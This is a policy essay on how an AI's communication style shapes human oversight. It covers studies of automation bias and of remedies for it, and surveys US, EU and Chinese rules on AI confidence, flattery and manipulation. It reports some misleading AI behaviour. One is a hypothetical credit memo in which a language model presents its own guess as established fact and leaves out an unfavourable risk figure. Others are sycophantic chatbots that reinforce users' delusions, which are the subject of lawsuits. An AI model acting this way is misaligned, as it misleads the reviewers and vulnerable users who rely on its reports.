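Suppose a wholesale bakery asks a large US bank for $400,000 to buy ovens. The bank would earn about 3% of the loan over the next year and lose about 60% of it in a default, so it would break even at a default probability of roughly 5%. Its credit model estimates a 4% chance of default if the bakery's sales hold steady, 3% if they grow by a tenth, and 15% if they fall by almost half.

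At 4%, the expected loss is $9,600 against earnings of $12,000, so the loan looks modestly profitable. At 15%, the expected loss is $36,000. Showing a loan officer the range, rather than only the 4%, gives them a reason to hesitate and ask what could halve the bakery's sales.

A language model reads the same file and drafts a credit memo, the document in which a bank sets out the case for a loan:

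> Hartwell Bakery is well established, has strong revenue growth, and can comfortably service the proposed debt. Its supermarket contract, which accounts for 45% of sales, is up for renewal in March. We expect it to be renewed, given management's long track record. We recommend approval.

The memo is better than the estimate in one respect, because it names the event that could halve sales. But it then dismisses the danger by saying "renewal is expected". Nobody in the file predicts that the supermarket will renew, and the wording doesn't show that the language model made this prediction itself. A hurried reader could easily think it came from a colleague who had called the supermarket.

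The rules apply to the two outputs very differently:

| Rule | Default probability with a range | Credit memo |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance of 2011 (rescinded) | Applies to the estimate and to the report that shows it | Probably not a model, but needs a rigorous control process |
| US guidance of 2026 | Applies to the estimate, with no advice on showing the range | Excluded as generative AI |
| OCC examiner framework of 2026 | Less relevant, because the credit model is not generative | Relevant to examiners, but sets no requirements |
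| UK statement SS1/23 | Would apply at a bank within its scope | Would arguably apply, because outputs can be qualitative |

Under the 2026 guidance, independent experts should test the credit model and compare its estimates with real defaults. The bank decides whether the loan officer sees the 15%. For the memo, the bank relies on its own policies, and an OCC examiner may ask who reviews the text and how the bank tested the tool. If the bank bought the tool, guidance on managing vendors could also matter. The agencies asked for comments on a new version of that guidance in September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

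How closely anyone reviews an AI tool may depend on how the bank describes it. The OCC names credit decisions among the uses its framework covers, but it also gives "internal drafting assistance" as an example of a use that could pose less risk than a simple program with the power to move money. A tool that writes credit memos is a drafting assistant in the sense that a person makes the decision. But if the credit committee reads only the memo, the draft may largely determine the committee's decision.

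The rules are hardest to apply when the two outputs are combined. Suppose the memo adds that "our credit model puts default risk at a low 4%". Validators have tested the 4%, but the language model chose the word "low" and left out the 15%. Under the 2011 guidance, the language model would arguably have counted as the credit model's reporting component, so validators would have had to check whether its sentence was complete and indicated the estimate's limitations. The 2026 guidance still covers the estimate but no longer covers the sentence that reports it to the committee.

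## Do awareness, training and second reviewers reduce over-reliance?

Most oversight mandates leave the AI's message alone and try to improve the reviewer or the review procedure. Six remedies recur in laws and guidance, and the evidence for them is thinner than their popularity suggests:

| Remedy | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telling reviewers about automation bias | Weak | It may help people resist wrong advice, but not notice what the system missed |
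| Training reviewers in AI | Largely untested | Trained doctors still follow wrong advice, and the trials had no untrained group |
| General warnings | Weak | A warning helped on one task and not on another |
| Power to override | Necessary, but weak alone | Many overrides are mistakes, and some employers discourage them |
| A second reviewer | Depends on the procedure | Discussion increases reliance on the AI, while independent judgments raise accuracy but miss more AI errors |
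| Deciding before seeing the output | Effective in some tasks | It can reduce over-reliance, but people then tend to ignore good advice |

### Telling reviewers about automation bias

The most direct test of awareness is a flight simulation published in 2000, in which Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because a person who knows about the bias can double-check an instruction on the screen but has nothing to check when an alert is missing.

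The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since run a much larger experiment on a related kind of awareness. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. A third worked alone, and the rest saw grades from one of two AIs. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" AI used both and strongly favoured men, and the researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

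Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Professionals working alone favoured women, those using the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those using the generic AI favoured men. Knowing about the problem did not stop the AI from influencing them.

The experiment cannot measure the disclosure's effect, because everyone with the generic AI received it. The researchers also paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by consistently following either AI. This gave them a financial reason to use a tool they knew could discriminate. Real recruiters may have a similar reason. In follow-up interviews and workshops, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and a notice about cognitive bias does not address that.

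Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so blind obedience was not the main problem either. They overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred. A warning against automation bias could make this worse by giving them a justification for ignoring good advice.

### Training reviewers in AI

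*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations.

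Training clearly does not make doctors immune to wrong advice. The trial measures how far such advice misleads trained doctors, but it can't show how much the training helped, because both groups had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done much worse, or just as badly. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, from the same research programme, has the same limitation, because all 60 of its participants were trained.

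Professional experience gives some protection against over-reliance, but not enough. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues cut correct ratings among moderately experienced radiologists from 81.3% to 24.8%, almost as steep a drop as among beginners. Most of the protection came only with the highest level of experience, which a short training course cannot provide.

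Expertise in a field may also be a different skill from judging an AI's advice about it. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, points out that judges are highly trained in their own work, but that there is little research on how to help them assess AI advice better.

The content of the training probably matters more than its length. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers real examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which seeing failures directly during training reduced automation bias. It also describes a way to continue this training on the job. Airport X-ray software sometimes inserts a fictional weapon into the image of a bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. The Spanish agency's "forced error" mode for AI uses the same idea, but only in a test environment. Exposure to failures is more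 promising than a general course because it lets people practise what oversight requires.

### Attaching a general warning

Many chatbots display a reminder to check important information. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a disclaimer with two changes to the advice itself. They gave 400 US crowd workers difficult logic questions from the law school admission test. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and answered again.

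One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words that the model had been least sure about when generating the text. The fourth group received an argument for the answer, but had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers cases in which the advice differed from a participant's first answer:

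| What participants saw | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| An argument without the answer | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong. The other two made participants less likely to follow wrong advice, but seem to have made them warier of right advice too. Highlighting also made participants rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

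This is a surprisingly good result for a disclaimer that gives no information about the particular answer. But none of the three changes improved people's discrimination in the experiment's other task, estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. The disclaimer also did not significantly raise the share of logic questions that participants finally answered correctly.

Each participant saw the disclaimer only a few times, in a session that typically lasted under ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a constant warning, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. A doctor who sees the same disclaimer under every recommendation for a year may therefore respond to it very differently from a crowd worker who has seen it only a few times.

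### Giving reviewers the power to override

Reviewers can correct an AI's errors only if they have the power to override it, but they sometimes override correct advice too. In a preregistered experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. About two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Participants overrode about 39% of wrong advice and 28% of correct advice, so they were only modestly better than chance at choosing when to intervene. More detailed interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell correct advice from wrong advice.

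An employer can also keep reviewers from using the authority a rule gives them. The EDPS describes the algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers were allowed to change a classification, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

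Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments, could in theory reject an automated debt notice. According to the EDPS, internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review. More tentative wording on the screen would probably have made little difference to employees judged by how many cases they completed.

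The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for better guidance on when to override the AI system. Such guidance would be a useful addition to most mandates, which give reviewers the power to override but leave them to decide when to use it.

### Adding a second reviewer

Whether two people catch more errors than one depends on how they work together. Two-person crews in Skitka and colleagues' 2000 simulation did no better than people working alone. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, in which 326 crowd workers used the COMPAS risk score to help predict whether defendants would reoffend. Some decided alone, and others discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

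Groups followed the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate. Judging by the chat logs, this was probably because members often used the AI's prediction as their starting point and sometimes let it break the tie when they disagreed. Discussion did have some benefits, since groups were more confident when they overturned a wrong prediction and their accuracy was more equal across defendants of different races.

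Independent opinions seem more useful than discussion. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) tested showing people a second opinion alongside the AI's recommendation. This reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance when the second opinion always appeared. Letting people choose when to ask for one prevented that increase in some cases.

A more radical option is to keep the AI's advice from both reviewers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this using more than 41,000 recorded human decisions from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and reoffending. On average, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting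 them decide.

However, the procedure was worse than the usual arrangement at catching the AI's mistakes, trailing it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. It still came out ahead overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the procedure did better by 10.4 points.

A simple calculation explains the trade-off. Suppose that each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, that a case has only two possible answers, and that their errors are independent. The procedure gets a case right in three ways:

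- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The AI is wrong, and both people are right: 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098.
- The first person is wrong, and the AI and the second person are right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

These add up to 82.6%, which is better than either a person or the AI alone. But when the AI is wrong, both people must be right to correct it, which happens only 49% of the time. One person working without AI would have been right 70% of the time.

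Whether this is better oversight depends on what the oversight is for. A hospital that wants the most correct diagnoses should prefer the procedure, but it is less suitable where a law relies on people mainly to stop the AI's errors. The procedure also needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and it works best when that person is highly skilled.

In this design, nobody reads the AI's advice before deciding, so an overconfident or flattering message cannot influence their decision. A computer can easily compare two yes-or-no answers, but comparing a doctor's treatment plan with an AI's four-paragraph one requires another judgement.

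Few mandates specify any of this, and even the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification lets both people see the system's result first. The EDPS distinguishes between having a second reviewer check the first one's decision and having two reviewers assess a case without knowing each other's view. It notes that having them assess the case separately encourages independent thinking.

### Deciding before seeing the output

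A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced over-reliance on an AI more than explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

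Later results are less encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, forcing functions reduce automation bias fairly reliably in single decisions, but their effect depends on the setting. It cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. These people may also be the most likely to accept an AI's answer without reading it, so forcing functions could fail to help the reviewers who need them most.

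Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not prevent over-reliance either. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, and those who then saw plain advice still switched to wrong answers 56% of the time. No group skipped this step, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people relied on the AI too little rather than too much. When its advice contradicted their own judgement, they kept their answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, which protects them from bad advice but also leads them to reject good advice. The crowd workers who answered the logic questions did barely better than chance without help, so they may have had less reason to defend their answers.

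For tasks that are not urgent, the EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the AI's answer, partly because comparing the two answers makes automation bias easier to detect. If a loan officer records "reject" and changes it to "approve" after reading the AI's memo, an auditor can see that the memo changed the decision and can examine its wording. If the officer recorded only the final decision, the auditor would have no trace of the AI's influence.

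But some software, as in the warfarin example, already comments only after the doctor enters an order, so a rule requiring a prior decision would change nothing there.

### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

Green argues that if people cannot reliably correct an algorithm, requiring them to oversee it can do harm. The requirement gives a government agency a reason to adopt a faulty or controversial system, because a person will supposedly catch its errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. The Wisconsin court's decision on COMPAS fits this argument, since the court accepted the score partly because judges had discretion.

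Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan democratically before the agency could adopt the system. Under this proposal, an awareness notice would count as a safeguard only if somebody had shown that it improved decisions.

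People can sometimes oversee AI well. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit. The AI alone was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement. Reviewers who used the AI followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they did better than the AI alone on most requirements. Overall, correct advice helped reviewers more than over-reliance hurt them.

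The type of task may explain the difference. A reviewer can check a claim about a court filing against the filing itself, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. Human oversight may therefore work well when an AI's answers are easy to verify and badly when they are predictions. This weakens Green's general claim, but the claim remains strong for risk scores, which governments often use to make decisions about people.

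Another reply is that reviewers can be useful even if they do not improve accuracy. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically responsible. That is a good reason to have a person in charge, but it also strengthens Green's point about blame if the person had no realistic chance of noticing the error.

The EDPS accepts much of Green's criticism but still sees a role for individual reviewers. Its 2025 paper lists 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that reviewers know when to intervene, that they have the authority to do so, and that a person can make up for a defective system. The EDPS treats oversight as one safeguard among several and sets four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real authority, and intentions that fit the role.

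This position is more practical for systems already in use, where an agency still needs someone to handle today's cases. But Green's demand for evidence still applies. An organisation could meet all four conditions and still have reviewers who accept most of the system's wrong answers, and it would learn this only by measuring their decisions. The EDPS recommends regular external audits that examine, among other things, how much reviewers depend on the system and whether they should see its output before or after making their own judgement.

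### Comparing reviewer remedies with changes in presentation

No experiment appears to have directly compared training or awareness of automation bias with a change in how the AI presents its answers. The experiment by Bo and colleagues comes closest, but its disclaimer could count as either kind of measure, because it addresses the reviewer's habits and appears on the screen as part of the message. The researchers compared each version only with plain advice, so the results do not establish that a disclaimer works better than highlighting.

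A trial from June 2026 shows what presentation can add to training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light.

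The doctors with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). So doctors could still improve after training, and a change on the screen achieved some of that improvement. But the ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors received new information about each case as well as a new display. A traffic light based on ChatGPT's own confidence might have worked less well, and the trial did not test whether wording the same advice more cautiously would have helped.

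A direct comparison would need four groups of reviewers: one with training, one with a changed presentation, one with both and one with neither. All four would have to see the same mixture of right and wrong advice. Without such a trial, a hospital that can afford a training course or a redesigned screen, but not both, has little basis for choosing between them.

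## Which rules already govern how an AI speaks?

Governments regulate how AI systems communicate, but mostly outside oversight law, in areas such as procurement, professional licensing and consumer protection. Some of these rules ban particular words. Most of the rules protect patients, children and other members of the public, not the professionals who review AI outputs at work.

### Stated confidence in US federal contracts

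The broadest American rule on stated confidence is in an order about political bias, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed in July of that year. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Ideological neutrality" bars models from manipulating answers to favour an ideology. "Truth-seeking" requires them to be truthful, to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

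That last duty applies to the answer on the screen, which neither Article 14 nor the current bank guidance clearly covers. But it depends on the state of the evidence, not on how sure the model is. Suppose a caseworker asks a model for the income limit of a housing benefit. The government publishes the limit, so reliable information is complete and consistent. A model that is only 55% sure of the figure could state it without qualification and not breach the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, though a wrong figure might breach the duty to be truthful. The exam questions that Steyvers and colleagues used also had known answers, so the duty to acknowledge uncertainty would not have required the models to express any doubt about them.

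The Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 11 December 2025) implements the executive order. It binds agencies directly and vendors through their contracts with agencies. Agencies must include terms on the two principles in every new order for a language model and should add them to existing contracts where practicable. They had until 11 March 2026 to give their staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

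It covers some professional reviewers. In a footnote, the budget office gives the example of a model that summarises cybersecurity incidents for a security operations centre, where it says truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality. An analyst reading the summary has to decide whether to believe it, much like a doctor reading a recommendation.

The memo requires little evidence of how a model communicates. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users and a channel for feedback. None of these has to include data on how often the model acknowledges uncertainty when it should. An agency can also request the instructions that govern how the model responds to incomplete or contradictory information, its honesty scores on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones, or features that make it cite its sources.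 Agencies would learn much more about communication style from these requests, but they are optional. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts.

The sanctions are commercial. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order it must charge the vendor for the cost of removing the system. Nobody else can enforce the order, so a family that lost a benefit because an official believed an overconfident answer would have no claim under it.

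### How the wording changed in an actual contract

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) gave its purchasing staff a clause to insert into contracts. The accompanying letter repeats the principle about acknowledging uncertainty, but the clause omits it and defines truth-seeking as "factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations".

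This small change requires contractors to disclose a model's limitations in the manual rather than in its answers. A contractor could document that its model is unreliable on state tax credits, for example, and the model could still answer questions about them without expressing doubt. The clause does require "clear end-user guidance and warnings" about such limitations, so staff should learn of them somehow, but they wouldn't be told which answers to check.

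Another sentence in the same clause partly makes up for this. Contractors may not design or configure the system in a way that "obscures or misrepresents the limits of the system's reliability or authority". Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to governing communication style for the benefit of reviewers. It appears under the heading "Human accountability", next to an acknowledgement that AI outputs are only advisory. An official could plausibly argue that a system obscures the limits of its reliability if it writes "clearly" in front of every answer. The contractor would reply that the documentation describes those limits accurately, and the clause does not settle who is right.

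The department can demand a free correction when outputs are repeatedly misleading, withhold payment, suspend functions of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. The clause also applies to subcontractors. It does not cover national security systems or the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

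Other agencies may write the principle differently. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the government, has proposed its own language-model clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the agency substantially revised its March version in June after industry objected, and the revised clause is mainly about safeguarding data.

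Buying rules are an easy place to start because a customer can ask for modest wording without restricting what anyone else may say. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. A hospital or bank that buys the same model benefits from the federal terms only if the vendor changes the product for everyone.

### Implied authority in health advice

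California also bars AI systems from sounding trustworthy by using titles that imply a health care licence. The state's health licensing laws have long made it a crime for an unlicensed person to use such titles or letters, such as "M.D.", and Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, extends these bans to software. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Health care professions* (2025) describes the bill as a clarification that puts AI developers and deployers under the same oversight as everyone else.

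The California Legislature's *Health care professions* (2025) adds its own ban on any "term, letter, or phrase" that indicates or implies that a licensed human is providing the AI's care, advice, reports or assessments. The ban covers advertising and the way the system functions, so it applies to a chatbot's own sentences. Licensing boards enforce it and can seek an injunction. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation, which could become expensive for software that uses one in thousands of messages a day.

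The terse warfarin message would break this law if the software signed it "J. Reyes, PharmD". Without the signature, it is lawful however commanding it sounds, because the law covers words that imply a licence, not a confident clinical tone. A phrase like "In my years on the ward" is harder to judge, because it contains no protected title but implies that the speaker is a human professional.

The text does not limit the ban to software for patients, so it would also protect a doctor who received the signed message. Doctors may not need this protection, since the radiologists in the X-ray experiment did not find a human source more reassuring. A patient looking for a diagnosis may well react differently.

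Under an older California law, human review can remove the need to disclose AI use. Clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must normally say so and explain how to reach a person. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed, on the assumption that the professional has caught any mistakes. It does not govern how the AI presents its draft to that professional.

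### Human-like manner in companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, have prompted the most direct rules on tone. California's Senate Bill 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), also in force since January 2026, applies to systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs. The law regulates these systems because of their human-like manner, but does not prohibit that manner. If a reasonable person would think they were talking to a human, the operator must tell them clearly that they are not.

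Operators have further duties when they know a user is a minor. They must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. They must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. For users of any age, operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on a state agency.

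The law does not address flattery. A chatbot can praise every decision a user makes, as long as the user knows it is software. This leaves a large gap, because people can enjoy and trust a flattering system without mistaking it for a person. In the experiments on sycophancy discussed earlier, participants knew they were using an AI.

The law's scope matters even more for reviewers, because it exempts a bot used only for customer service, a business's operations, internal research, technical assistance or "productivity and analysis related to source information". That describes most software that drafts credit memos or summarises medical records. The law might still cover a general-purpose chatbot, since people also use it for other things. The law firm ZwillGen reads the law as applying to any system that can serve a user's social or emotional needs. But a loan officer who consults such a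 chatbot at work already knows it is not a person, so the notice would add little.

Similar disclosure rules are common. ZwillGen compares California's notice with requirements in Colorado, Utah, Maine and the EU. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, for users of all ages. It also exempts tools for employee productivity.

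Washington State's HB 2225 goes further. Passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, it requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, including excessive praise meant to foster emotional attachment or prolong use. The rule covers flattery only when it has such a purpose and is directed at minors, so it would not apply to a chatbot that congratulated a doctor on a bad prescription.

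### The attorneys general and sycophancy

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, have tried to curb AI flattery without waiting for new legislation. In a letter of 9 December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states and territories told 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to act on "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026 (Attorneys General, 2025). The letter cites deaths, hospitalisations for psychosis and conversations in which chatbots assured distressed users that they were sane.

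The attorneys general call a model sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by being overly flattering, validating doubts or urging impulsive actions. This definition covers both manner and content, which makes sense because the two often occur together. Their definition of a delusional output is much less useful, because it is so broad that a provider could hardly avoid producing such outputs. It includes any output that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", and also any that is human-like. A wrong date in a plain list and "I was worried about this one" before good advice would both qualify.

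Some of the demands are better targeted than the definitions. The attorneys general point out that many companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward agreement over truth. They want companies to train the raters, test models for sycophancy before release and separate safety decisions from revenue decisions. These steps address the cause, and the separation from revenue is particularly sensible given the evidence that people prefer to return to a model that flatters them. But the demand for a permanent warning on the input screen has the weakness that Bo and colleagues identified in constant disclaimers.

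The letter is not itself law but relies on laws covering unfair and deceptive practices, defective products, failure to warn and children's privacy. The attorneys general argue that sycophancy is a *dark pattern*, a design that impairs people's autonomy, and that using one could make a company liable. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the signatories, who come from both parties. Six signatories have since sued OpenAI, along with three attorneys general who did not sign.

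Florida sued first, filing against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General (2026) calls ChatGPT's sycophancy "a design feature" in the complaint and argues that it is particularly dangerous for adolescents. The case relies mainly on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission that its GPT-4o model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida wants civil penalties and, among other changes, limits on the data OpenAI collects from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

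Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of engineering ChatGPT to be agreeable to build trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Iowa alleges that the chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

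These are allegations, and the states will have to connect the chatbot's agreeable manner to specific harm. That may be difficult where the content itself was dangerous, since instructions for combining drugs could kill someone even if the chatbot phrased them coldly. A court could therefore rule against OpenAI without deciding whether flattery is unlawful.

A settlement might produce clearer rules on style than a judgment would. The Associated Press reports that Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in August 2026, when it settled claims by nearly every state. An agreement with OpenAI could include tests for sycophancy or limits on simulated affection. But it would bind only OpenAI, and it probably wouldn't cover software for professionals because the states are focused on teenagers.

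### Manipulation and disclosure in the EU and China

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It has been in force since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

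The ban can apply when professionals are deceived. The harm may fall on someone other than the person deceived, so the ban could cover software that manipulated a doctor into giving a patient the wrong drug. It also applies whether or not the system is high-risk. Yet the threshold is very high. If a drug company paid a software maker to describe its drug in warmer and more certain terms than a safer competing drug, that might well count as a purposefully deceptive technique. If a language model sounded too sure because its training rewarded fluent answers, that probably would not count, even if it misled more doctors.

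Since August 2026, the disclosure rule in Article 50 has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. It is obvious to most reviewers, such as a recruiter who opens a tool called "AI shortlist". Article 50 does not require the provider to tell the recruiter how reliable the shortlist is.

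The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for several serious risks, including harmful manipulation through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This includes manipulation of people who make high-stakes decisions. But the code deals with manipulation on a large scale or with very serious effects, and routine overconfidence in a credit memo is a much smaller problem.

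The planned Digital Fairness Act may eventually cover style in more detail. The European Commission intends it to address dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so it binds nobody yet. As a consumer law, it would protect people who buy products for themselves more clearly than employees who use products their employer bought.

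The draft rules on human-like interactive services that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 cover AI that simulates human personality, ways of thinking and ways of communicating in order to interact with people emotionally. This description closely resembles a definition of communication style. Providers would have to tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They could not make psychological control or dependence a design goal. The draft would also forbid misleading users or setting "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. However, it applies to services that offer the public emotional interaction, so it would not cover a hospital's prescribing software, even if that software manipulated a reviewer into an unreasonable decision.

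### Who gets the protection

Sorted by the part of communication style they affect, the rules reach professional reviewers in only a few places:

| Rule | Part of style | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 | Does it protect professional reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order 14319 and memo M-26-04 | Stated confidence | Federal agencies, and vendors by contract | In force, with the memo due to expire in December 2027 | Yes, federal staff |
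| Energy Department clause | Implied reliability and authority | Contractors | In use since May 2026 | Yes, the department's staff |
| California AB 489 | Implied health licence | Developers and deployers | In force | Yes, on its wording |
| California SB 243 | Human-like manner | Operators of companion chatbots | In force | Rarely, because it exempts most workplace tools |
| Washington HB 2225 | Praise and attachment | Operators of companion chatbots | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, the rule on praise is for minors |
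| Attorneys general's letter | Flattery and human-like manner | Nobody, though it invokes binding laws | Nine states have sued OpenAI | Not specifically |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation and deception | Providers and deployers | In force | Yes, but only in extreme cases |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure of AI | Providers | In force since August 2026 | Rarely, because they usually know |
| EU code of practice | Persuasion and deception | Companies that sign it | Voluntary | Only against serious manipulation |
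| Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative design | Businesses that sell to consumers | Planned | Unlikely |
| China's measures | Emotional manipulation and dependence | Providers of human-like services | Published as a draft in December 2025 | Not specifically |

It makes sense to protect the public first, because a lonely 14-year-old has no training, no colleague to ask and no case file to check, and the harm can be fatal. The experiments on trained doctors and the courts' recent dealings with lawyers give little support to the assumption that professionals know better, which may also have influenced legislators.

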